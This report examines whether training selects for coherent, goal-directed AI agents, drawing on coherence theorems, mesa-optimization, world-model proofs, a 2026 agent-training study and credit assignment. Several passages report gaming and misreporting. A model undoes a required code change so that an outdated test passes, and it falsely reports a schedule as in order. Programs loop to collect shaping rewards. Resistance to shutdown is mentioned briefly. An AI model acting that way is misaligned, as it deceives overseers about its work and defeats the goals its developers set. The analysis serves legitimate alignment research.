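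Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should assign something like health points when deciding whom to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it would help with that decision, but thought it would mislead anyone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because a liver works through cells and chemical pathways. Ngo's objection seems to me the more serious one for predicting what training builds.

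Gradient descent likewise adjusts weights, and a utility function describes the result at a much coarser level.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues that the case for utility maximisation fails at completeness, which looks like the most harmless of the four axioms because a chooser faced with two options has to do something. He distinguishes two ways of having no preference between two options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap violates completeness, so no utility function represents its preferences.

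A gap in an agent's preferences can lead to a loss. Suppose the agent can take the egg now, or give it up and choose later between the album and a slightly damaged egg. It has no preference between the egg and the album, so it might give up the egg. It also has no preference between the album and the damaged egg, so it might then take the damaged egg, which is strictly worse than the egg it gave up.

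However, the agent's preferences don't force it to do this, and Thornley offers a rule that prevents it: the agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg, the agent rules out the damaged egg and takes the album. The rule blocks every money pump for completeness.

The rule never makes an agent that looks ahead act against its own preferences. Suppose it ruled out B because B is worse than A, which the agent had turned down, and so forced the agent to take C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Every option at the later stage would then be worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Thornley argues that if an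 agent lacks this knowledge or foresight, we can blame the loss on that rather than on its preferences.

Doubts about completeness also weaken the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. Thornley has also proposed a use for incomplete preferences, which is to build agents with no preference between being shut down and staying on, in the hope that they would not resist the shutdown button.

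Wentworth and Lorell (2023) reply in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to close them. They imagine John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

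John and David can do better by agreeing in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto. Suppose they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 30% and pepperoni 40% without an agreement. If John allows enough swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David allows enough from anchovy to pepperoni, they might end up with 20%, 30% and 50%. On the scores Wentworth and Lorell give them, David's average rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. They use random numbers to settle how often each gives way, to keep the amount of anchovy the same. Once the numbers are drawn, the pair acts on a more complete ranking than before. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such agreements remain attractive until the pair behaves like a single utility maximiser.

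Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive sketch and list several weaknesses. One is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement. They suggest that this would make sense if a designer, evolution or gradient descent did the planning and the agent only traded, which is close to the situation of a trained program. The argument also depends on John and David expecting the same offers.

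Thornley replied in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?* that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a "myopic veto rule". He agreed that this rule leads to dominated strategies but said that others don't. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gave a rule that avoids them. Under his rule, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and avoids any that another of these plans strictly dominated earlier. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. The result requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

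The rule may still gradually make the agent act as though its preferences were complete. After giving up the egg, for example, it will reliably choose the album over the damaged egg. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not come to prefer hay. It is carrying out an arbitrary choice. Petersen finds that more of the gaps in an agent's preferences can close when it meets options it had never considered, but he proves that in cases without chance events, some sets of options remain unranked however many choices the agent faces.

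Wentworth and Lorell identify real losses for an agent that follows the veto rule. Selection could remove these losses by completing the agent's preferences, or by giving the agent a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's. Both changes stop the losses, so selection against losses alone would not favor either one. The theorems don't show which change gradient descent finds more easily, because that depends on the networks and training tasks.

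### From preferences to reward

Training compares programs by reward. A policy with the highest possible expected reward on the training tasks can't go in circles that lower its expected reward on those tasks, because a policy that skipped the circles would score higher. This follows from the meaning of "highest" and doesn't require the coherence theorems. Real training stops well short of the highest possible reward, so it selects against such waste without eliminating it.

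The pressure also answers part of Shah's objection. If reward depends on how much fruit a program has at the end of an episode, training will work against any preference for circular trades, even though such a preference would be perfectly coherent. But fruit is the measure of success because the developers chose it when they wrote the reward, not because of the theorems.

A program can therefore lose reward without losing anything by its own preferences. The hospital administrator, for example, might value one child's life as much as the lives of five old people. If he then moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight old people to one that will save two children, he gains by his own ranking, since two children count for as much as ten old people. A board that counts only the number of lives saved will see six fewer and may replace him. Grace describes a similar case, in which someone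 refuses to buy a red ball for $13 and their AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. An AI that values red balls more on Tuesdays is not incoherent, but its owner has a reason to change it.

But a program could keep paying to swap drinks in a circle if spending coins did not reduce its reward. If the reward increased with each completed trade, training would strengthen the cycle.

Reward may also close preferential gaps for a reason unrelated to money pumps. It is a single number, so it ranks any two attempts that receive different scores. If the egg with an extra dollar earns more reward than the album, training will push the program to choose the egg and the dollar, even if it had a gap between the two options. Gaps are most likely to survive where the options earn the same reward, or where a developer trains for gaps, as Thornley proposes.

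A program that never wastes reward need not contain a ranking of outcomes. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* proposes that selected systems are best described as carrying out computations that correlated with higher performance in the past. A program could contain many such computations, each suited to some of its training tasks, and earn at least as much reward on those tasks as a program that scored every outcome and picked the best.

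## Does selection on many tasks favour one general procedure over many separate ones?

A program could do well on a thousand tasks by using a thousand separate rules or by applying one procedure to all of them. In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky claimed that searches carried out in many different orders will find shared patterns before separate rules. The argument that search selects for coherence depends on something like this claim, because separate rules could give a program broad abilities without any general skill at making its steps fit together.

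Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example. Our ancestors had more children because they were good at things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same abilities later let humans do physics and build nuclear power stations, which evolution had never selected for. Ngo thought this depended on a special constraint. Genes carry very little of what a parent has learned, so every child has to learn almost everything again, which favours a general ability to learn. A neural network doesn't have this constraint because it keeps what it has learned in its weights. Yudkowsky agreed that the constraint had made humans more agentic. He also thought gradient descent might conceivably build a superhuman designer of tiny machines out of a huge number of shallow, overlapping patterns, but he did not expect it to.

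### The argument from compression

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a reason to expect the shared procedure. It calls the training process the "base optimizer", and it calls a trained network that runs an optimisation of its own a "mesa-optimizer". Most networks that sort photographs are not mesa-optimizers, because they do not optimise anything when they sort a photograph, even though training optimised them.

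The argument is that some tasks require very complicated behaviour, while training tends to favour simple programs. Training should therefore favour short programs that can produce complicated behaviour. One way to do that is to store a method for working out what to do, instead of the right action for every case.

Suppose that a planner takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus 50 bits for each task it has to handle, and that a separate rule takes 200 bits per task. These numbers are only an illustration. For n tasks, the planner is shorter when

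1,000 + 50n < 200n

which means when n is greater than 6⅔. With six tasks the planner needs 1,300 bits and the rules need 1,200. With seven it needs 1,350 and they need 1,400, and with 100 it needs 6,000 and they need 20,000. The result depends heavily on how much the tasks have in common. If each task added 180 bits to the planner instead of 50, the planner would not be shorter until the 51st task.

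John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth (2022), gives the usual explanation of why gradient descent would favour shorter programs in *What's General-Purpose Search*. If a program needs only a few of a network's weights to have particular values, the rest can vary freely, so a great many settings of the weights produce that program and training is more likely to land on one of them. We can treat each bit in the example as a switch that must be in the right position. With seven tasks, the planner needs 50 fewer switches set correctly than the rules do, so 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many settings produce it.

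The compression argument would settle the matter if training selected at random among all the settings that work. But training moves in small steps, and each step has to improve the score. The first separate rule takes 200 bits and helps at once. The planner needs 1,050 bits before it can do even one task, so if a partial planner is useless, training may keep adding rules and never reach it. Yudkowsky's claim about the order of search therefore also requires parts of the shared procedure to be useful before the rest is there. This is plausible for coherence, since a habit such as checking whether the last step worked could help on many tasks by itself.

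### What a general search would look like

Wentworth uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan. His example is a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad before Christmas, moderate online debates and build a prototype of an office. The colleague did most of these only once, so he can't have learned a separate rule for each.

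Wentworth thinks people plan by ruling out nearly all possible plans without looking at any of them in full. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket first looks for a gap in their calendar, because time is scarce, and then picks a shop close to where they will be. They may notice that they have to go straight home afterwards so that the frozen food doesn't melt, and move the trip to the end of the day. Many people instead imagine search as producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which Wentworth considers wildly inefficient.

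Route-finding programs also break a problem into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can work out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland. Finding each route is the same kind of problem, so the program can use the same procedure with a different start and end. A search that accepts any goal therefore has an advantage over one built for a single goal, because it can also solve the smaller problems.

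An efficient search needs shortcuts, and a shortcut that helps in a maze won't help moderate a debate. If every new task needed new shortcuts, the planner would be hardly any shorter than a set of separate rules. Wentworth has two answers. The first is that there are general methods for producing shortcuts. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the solution as a guide. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so it makes sense to start with the corridors that bring us closer to the exit. The second is that shortcuts tend to depend more on the surroundings than on the goal. A busy person can use the rule of finding a free hour first to plan meetings, exercise and holidays.

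Tasks could share a need for coherence, among other things. A solution to one subproblem is no use if it ruins the solution to another. For example, going to a good shop at the wrong time of day would ruin the frozen food. A procedure that divides problems into parts therefore needs a way to make the solutions fit together, whatever the problem is about.

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thane Ruthenis added a pressure that doesn't depend on length. Agents in the real world often face new situations, for which they can't have memorised an answer. Separate rules for a hundred tasks don't help with the 101st, but a planner needs only a description of it. If developers keep giving a network new tasks, the separate rules may never become useful. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

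### The cost of searching

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* challenges the compression argument with programs that are short but take a long time to run. The shortest program for sorting a pack of cards, for example, is probably one that shuffles the pack until it is in order. With ten different cards, this would take about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. That reason doesn't apply to gradient descent, which adjusts a network with a fixed amount of computing power and memory. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computing power or memory the network uses for search is unavailable for other work.

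Suppose the planner in the example has to compare 500 candidates one after another. A network with 50 steps can't run it, even if the planner is a much shorter program than the rules. But the network can store thousands of rules in the weights it already has.

Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions. He thinks it favours weights whose squares add up to a small number, which isn't obviously the same thing. One weight of 10 adds 100 to that sum, while ten weights of 1 add only 10, although they may have the same total effect and take longer to describe.

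Vendrov makes several exceptions. A network trained on random mazes may learn to search, because mazes offer few regularities to exploit. Evolution may favour short descriptions more than gradient descent does, because a genome is small compared with the brain it helps to build. His argument also covers only what this report calls inner search, in which a program compares candidates and picks one. It leaves out programs that work like a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and responds to the difference without considering alternatives. Vendrov allows that gradient descent might favour very elaborate programs of this kind, and that they might be goal-directed.

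Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about the word "search". Vendrov thinks that people solving problems compare perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely mainly on abstractions and analogies, which he doesn't consider very search-like. Wentworth would call it search, because it can start from almost any problem and end in a plan. The claim about coherence doesn't depend on who is right, because a general procedure for keeping steps consistent could work either by comparing plans or by correcting errors as they arise.

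Wentworth's essay led Vendrov to give up much of his objection. He wrote in the comments that general methods for producing shortcuts were a strong reason to expect training to select for something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising directions first. He thought the fact that problems break down into similar smaller ones was an even stronger reason, but only for networks that feed their results back into themselves. The transformers behind language models did not do this within a single pass. Since then, developers have trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each fragment of text becomes input for the next, so the model can take thousands of steps on one problem, and Vendrov's limit on steps matters less than it did in 2022.

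Vendrov did not change his mind about compression. He argued that if training favoured short programs, people should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 to a tenth or a hundredth of its size, but its performance fell dramatically once they had roughly halved it. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that a network in which half the directions could vary freely would already be easy for training to find. Bushnaq also had some mathematical hints that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, which Vendrov said would be decisive for him if it held up. Researchers have since reported finding planning inside some trained networks, which is more direct evidence than anything in this exchange.

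### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 that AI need not take the form of a general agent. He described a future in which people use many AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or checking a design. Some services would develop new ones. Together they could do whatever a general agent could do, even though no service pursued a goal that covered all of their work.

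A city might use such services to build a bridge, with one surveying the river, another designing the structure and a third buying the materials. Each can be good at its own job without any general skill of coherence. But if the design needs a kind of steel that nobody can deliver before winter, someone has to notice and change the design or the schedule. The city's engineers might do this, or they might use another service to coordinate the rest. If that service also has to coordinate hospitals, films and elections, it will need a fairly general ability to make plans fit together. So Drexler's arrangement may still need the general skill, concentrated in a few places.

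Large developers have so far trained one model for many jobs. A customer can still run copies of that model as separate services, each with a short task and no access to the other copies. Drexler's view seems to me stronger as a proposal for how people could use AI than as a prediction of what a single training run on many tasks will produce.

### What a capable agent must know

An agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must have information about how its world works, and this information is common across the tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two versions of this claim, both about world models, which predict what will happen under different conditions or actions.

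The first deals with causes. Suppose a ship's captain checks a barometer each morning to decide whether to sail, because low readings go with storms. One day somebody resets the barometer and tells the captain. The captain will know to ignore the reading if he understands that the weather moves the needle, and not the other way round, but not if he knows only that low readings and storms go together. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that something similar holds very generally. If an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, including random mixtures of changes, someone who sees only its decisions can reconstruct all the causal relationships that affect how well those decisions turn out.

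In the proof, the outsider mixes two changes in different proportions and finds the proportion at which the agent's best decision switches. Each such proportion gives information about the hidden probabilities, and enough of them determine the whole model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstructed model has a small error proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causes.

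The result holds for almost all decision problems of the type it covers, and the only exceptions are those where the numbers happen to cancel out. But the type is narrow, because the agent's decision must not affect the conditions that determine whether it was a good one, just as the captain's decision doesn't affect the weather. The type includes diagnosing a patient or labelling a picture, but not building a house. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could work without this restriction.

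In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They assumed that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other, and that each action leads to its possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The proof does not depend on the agent having coherent preferences or on how it was trained.

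Suppose that an action leads to some result with probability P. Richens and colleagues proved that an outsider can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

A simplified version of the proof shows why. Pressing a button lights a lamp with some probability that the outsider doesn't know. The outsider gives the agent an either-or goal for the next 100 presses: make the lamp light at most 50 times, or make it light more than 50 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these, and a competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. The outsider then repeats the test with 51, 52 and so on in place of 50. If the agent switches from "more" to "at most" at around 70, the lamp probably lights on about 70% of presses. Longer sequences of presses give a more precise estimate.

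Suppose a result has an even chance and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The formula then gives an error of at most 7.5 percentage points when the goal length n is 101, and 2.4 points when n is 1,001. Even an agent that achieves only 10% of the best possible rate on goals of length 1,001 must contain information accurate to about 7 points. But if a result has only a 1% chance, the 90% agent with n = 101 could be wrong by 1.5 points, so it need not know that the result is possible.

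Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions because they failed completely at some goals of every length. The procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Suppose an agent has two buttons and wants the lamp to light on the next press. It only needs to know which button is better. It will make the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%, so an outsider can't use that choice to put limits on either number. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have a world model that anyone could extract from its choices. Only agents with goals that take several steps must have one.

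Training on many tasks could also demand different kinds of knowledge depending on whether the tasks give an agent new goals or new surroundings. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can pursue every goal in one fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but an agent that must cope with changes to the world needs to know this.

These theorems support the idea of one general procedure less than their titles suggest. An agent "contains" a world model in the sense that someone could calculate the model from its choices. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation and every goal would satisfy the theorem, because the outsider could question it about the lamp and get the same answers. Yet the table would consist entirely of separate entries. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists, not that the agent uses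 it to plan. The theorems rule out an agent that succeeds at many long tasks while its behaviour carries no information about the world, but they leave open how the agent organises that information. The case for one general procedure would also need the compression argument, to show that such a table is too long to learn.

A world model is also different from a goal. People can use the same map of London to reach different destinations. In the 2025 theorem, the goal comes from outside, and the agent must be able to pursue opposite goals equally well. The theorem proves that such an agent knows a great deal about its world, but it doesn't establish what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal.

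The 2025 proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe, which excludes nearly all real ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that limitation, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work for decisions under uncertainty.

### Work habits that carry over

If training on many tasks strengthens a shared skill of coherence, a model trained on one kind of work should make its steps fit together better in another. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) looks for this effect. The paper comes from Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

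They started with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with public weights, and gave it 363 tasks in 27 categories, such as spreadsheets, calendars, file systems and web browsing. None of the tasks involved software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model rarely solved the tasks at first, so the researchers trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with a reward based mainly on the fraction of a task's requirements that the final result met.

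The trained model did better on 40 similar tasks that the researchers had held back, and on five outside benchmarks:

| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back tasks | Office work like the training tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Helping customers by using tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling software functions | 55.7% | 59.2% |
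| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing and extending software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The software results are the most informative because the training tasks were so different from software tasks. Toolathlon is a weaker test of transfer because the training tasks were inspired by it and used some of the same tools.

Mehta and colleagues then compared what the two versions did on the same tasks. One difference was that the trained model kept track of the overall goal while it fixed a smaller problem. In a course-scheduling task, the original model noted that it could choose only courses at a certain level. When it then ran into a limit on credits, it swapped in a course from the wrong level and reported that everything was in order. In a programming task, the models had to change how a program handled certain characters, but an old test still checked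 for the previous behaviour. The original model undid the required change to make the test pass, while the trained model identified the test as out of date.

These are failures of plan coherence, in which a later step undoes an earlier one, and they look much the same in a timetable and in code. The trained model also checked its work more often, running a formal test in 73.3% of attempts across 731 software tasks, up from 37.5%. It looked up the same information less often and added fewer lines on average, 112 instead of 416. The reward had no separate term for keeping to the overall goal or for running tests. The model presumably picked up these habits because they helped it meet the requirements, or because Kimi K2.6 already had them.

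Mehta and colleagues did not measure the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately, so reward may have strengthened the habits or merely left them in place. The reward also gave partial credit for effort. An attempt that met fewer than half of the requirements could still score up to 0.40 out of 1 for making tool calls, using a variety of tools and finishing normally. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning to keep trying. The researchers did not train a second model without this partial credit, which would have helped to separate persistence from better planning.

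They also did only one full training run, and chose their detailed examples mainly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. Examples chosen this way will tend to show good habits in the trained model. The counts across all 731 software tasks avoid that problem, but running more tests and writing shorter patches don't prove that a model plans better.

When the researchers trained the model on the same 363 tasks a second and third time, performance stopped improving and then fell. They suspect that the model had started to fit those tasks too closely, and that more varied tasks would have helped more than further repetition.

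## Do rewards and credit assignment reward coherence?

Mehta and colleagues left open whether reward had improved their model's work habits. The fourth step of the argument implies that it had, as long as credit assignment was correct. Only some training methods strengthen coherence, and which ones do depends a good deal on choices that look minor, such as whether a late success counts for less than an early one.

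### What a detour costs

Suppose a program starts in state X and can step straight to a goal that gives a reward of 1. It can also loop from X to Y to Z and back to X before stepping to the goal. The loop earns no reward and changes nothing, so taking it is a small failure of plan coherence, like the cook salting the water and then pouring it away.

Reinforcement learning scores an attempt by its return, which adds up the rewards and usually counts later ones for less:

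G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal returns 1. A detour of one lap earns nothing for three steps and then 1, so it returns 0.9³ = 0.729. Two laps return 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. A training process that raises the expected return will tend to remove the detour, even though no rule forbids circling.

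With γ = 1, the detour also returns 1, as would a thousand laps before reaching the goal. The developer could instead subtract 0.01 for each step, which gives 0.99 for the direct route and 0.96 for the detour. A limit of three steps would end the episode before the detour reached the goal, but a limit of 100 steps would allow 33 laps without lowering the return. Without a discount, a step penalty or a tight limit, extra laps don't reduce the return.

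A strong discount also discourages a program from waiting for larger rewards. With γ = 0.9, training favours a reward of 0.8 now over a reward of 1 three steps later, and a reward of 1 on the hundredth step counts for only about 0.00003. A developer who wants a program to finish long projects therefore needs a γ close to 1. But with γ = 0.999 the detour returns 0.997, so a discount that suits long projects hardly penalises a short detour.

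### How local corrections can add up

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, gives the clearest support for Yudkowsky's claim that many local repairs add up to something close to a global order. The program keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state s. After moving from s to the next state s′ and receiving reward r, it compares its old estimate with what it has just learned and closes part of the gap:

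V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The number α sets how much of the gap it closes. Suppose α is 1, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. When the program first steps from X to the goal, V(X) becomes 1. The next time it passes from Z to X, V(Z) becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When it later passes from Y to Z, V(Y) becomes 0.81. Starting the circle from X is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which is the return of the whole detour, although no step of the calculation used anything more than one move ahead.

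The same thing happens on a path of any length. If the gap is zero at every step, then V(s₀) = r₁ + γV(s₁), V(s₁) = r₂ + γV(s₂), and so on. Substituting each equation into the one before it gives V(s₀) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which is the true return.

Pairwise preferences can still form a cycle, as the café customer's did. Such a cycle is harder to form in a program that gives every state a number, because the numbers must be consistent all the way around. For a circle with no rewards, consistency requires V(X) = 0.9³V(X), so V(X) must be zero.

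Without a discount, the equation becomes V(X) = V(X), which every number satisfies. Suppose the program starts with a mistaken estimate of 5 for X, Y and Z. It then rates going round above taking a reward of 1, and each state's estimate matches its neighbour's, so there is no gap to correct. The program could circle until it stepped to the goal by chance. With γ = 0.9, each estimate moves toward nine tenths of its neighbour's. All three shrink until the program rates going round below the goal and leaves the loop. Local corrections produce a global order here partly because the discount makes a reward worth less with each lap that delays it.

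These results hold for a program that stores a separate number for each state and visits all of them often enough. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so correcting its estimate for one state can make its estimate for another less accurate.

### One score for a whole attempt

Estimates of value matter only if they change what a program does. Policy-gradient methods change it directly, by making some actions more likely and others less likely:

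w_new = w + η Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In this formula, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the program takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and the slope gives the change in weights that raises that probability fastest. The advantage, Aₜ, is the expected return after taking the action minus the expected return from that state in general. If the program normally goes straight to the goal, starting the circle has an advantage of 0.729 − 1 = −0.271, so training makes the program less likely to start it. With no discount, the advantage of starting the circle is zero.

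Language-model training often uses a substitute that takes less computation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in this kind of training, describes group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as one of the methods that give every token (a word or fragment of one) in an attempt the same advantage. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training process compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1.

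Suppose one of the successful attempts went round the circle. Each of its steps gets +1, including the wasted ones, so this update makes circling more likely. If one of the failed attempts had also gone round, its wasted steps would get −1 and the two effects would roughly cancel. Over many groups, a step that doesn't affect success appears at the same rate in successes and failures, so on average the updates make it neither more nor less likely, though luck can still strengthen a useless habit for a while.

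However, a reward for success alone does discourage wasted steps to the extent that they cause failure. Suppose half of the attempts in a large group take the detour, and 40% of those succeed, compared with 60% of the rest, because a longer attempt leaves more room for mistakes. The steps of the detour then get an average credit of −0.2, and those of the direct route get +0.2.

Once the model succeeds every time, all four attempts score 1 and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't push a model that reliably takes 90 steps on a 30-step job to take fewer. A small penalty for length restores that pressure. If each step subtracts 0.01, two direct attempts of one step each score 0.99, and two detours of four steps each score 0.96. The average is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Because the calculation divides by the standard deviation,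 a difference of 0.03 in score affects training as strongly as the difference between success and failure.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Giving every step the same credit is crude, and it becomes cruder as attempts get longer. Zhang reports that tasks involving tools usually take from ten to more than a hundred rounds, and that in one programming set-up the agents averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call in the third round makes an attempt fail, all the sound work after it gets the same penalty as the mistake. Averaging over enough attempts still gives the right result, but each score covers so many steps that it is weak evidence about any one of them.

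Zhang counted 56 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 whose main contribution was a way of assigning credit for results to a language model's actions. Some of these methods estimate the value of each step, and others use a finished attempt to estimate what would have happened if the model had acted differently. *Self-Credit* (2026) proposes rescaling credit within a group of attempts at a long task.

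The most direct way to judge a step is to go back and try something else. A developer could save the program's situation at X, run many attempts from there that go round the circle and many that go straight on, and compare the average results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of how much the choice mattered, as long as the developer restores everything that could affect the outcome and treats both sets of attempts alike afterwards. Restoring everything is easy in a simulated maze but harder if the model has sent an email or changed a live website.

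Records of past attempts can't always show which action is better, however many there are. Zhang proves this with a small example, adapted here to server repair. A model fixes servers by restarting them or by reinstalling their software. There are two equally common faults, and the log doesn't record which one a server had. The model always picks a repair that works, using a cue that also isn't in the log, so the log contains only successes. Restarting might cure both faults and reinstalling only one, or the reverse. Both possibilities produce the same log, so no calculation based on the log can determine which repair is better in general.

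Correct credit assignment is therefore hard to achieve for long tasks. Of the 42 methods Zhang studied more closely, 32 were designed to cope with the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. Some of these use another model to judge whether a step looks useful. That model may reward steps that *look* coherent, such as writing a tidy plan and announcing that everything is on track.

### When reward pays for going in circles

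A reward that arrives only at the end gives an untrained program little to learn from, so developers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. These rewards can teach the wrong behavior. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal by rewarding it for getting closer. The program learned to ride in a loop, because it collected a reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer and lost nothing on the part that took it away.

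We can make the same mistake in the small example by giving a bonus of 0.3 for each step from X to Y. With no discount, every lap adds 0.3, so a program that goes round ten times before taking the goal gets 4, while one that goes straight there gets 1. Discounting at γ = 0.9 doesn't prevent this, because one lap followed by the goal returns 0.3 + 0.729 = 1.029, which is still more than 1. At this discount, any bonus above 0.271 makes a lap worthwhile, and if one lap is worthwhile then so is the next, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

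Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The developer gives each state a number Φ, which they call its potential, and pays for each move the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that X has potential 0, Y has 0.3 and Z has 0.1. Without discounting, moving from X to Y to Z and back to X gives rewards of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which sum to zero, just as a walker who returns to the foot of a hill has gained no height, whatever route they took. With γ = 0.9, the rewards are 0.27, −0.21 and −0.10. Discounting multiplies the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so the total is again zero.

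Over a whole attempt, every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. If the goal has a potential of zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(start), whichever route the program takes. They can help a program learn faster without changing which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy the best one in some environment.

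This is close to the mathematics of money pumps. A trader can't lose by trading in a circle if every exchange fits one fixed scoring of holdings. Similarly, a program can't gain bonuses overall by going in a circle if they are based on one fixed scoring of states. When the bonuses don't fit any such scoring, the program can collect unlimited reward by repeating a cycle. Its behaviour would be coherent as a way of collecting reward but not as a way of reaching the goal. Training therefore passes on whatever order the reward has, and a developer who writes a reward with cycles in it will tend to get a program that follows them.

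The partial credit that Mehta and colleagues gave for tool calls carried some of this risk, although a cap limited it.

### Economies inside a program

The fourth step also covers programs whose parts compete for influence and gain it by contributing to a success. Researchers have built such programs deliberately. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the best known, which consists of many if-then rules, each with a numerical strength. When the conditions of several rules hold at once, each bids a fraction of its strength, perhaps an eighth, with more specific rules bidding more. The highest bidders act. Each winner gives its bid to the rules that set up its conditions, and later receives bids from the rules whose conditions it helped set up. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it.

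In a program that makes tea, for example, the rule that pours the tea receives the reward and passes some credit to the rule that boils the water, which passes some to the rule that fills the kettle. A rule grows stronger only while it receives more credit than it passes on, so it must usually be part of a chain that ends in reward. The program can assign credit this way without recording the whole chain.

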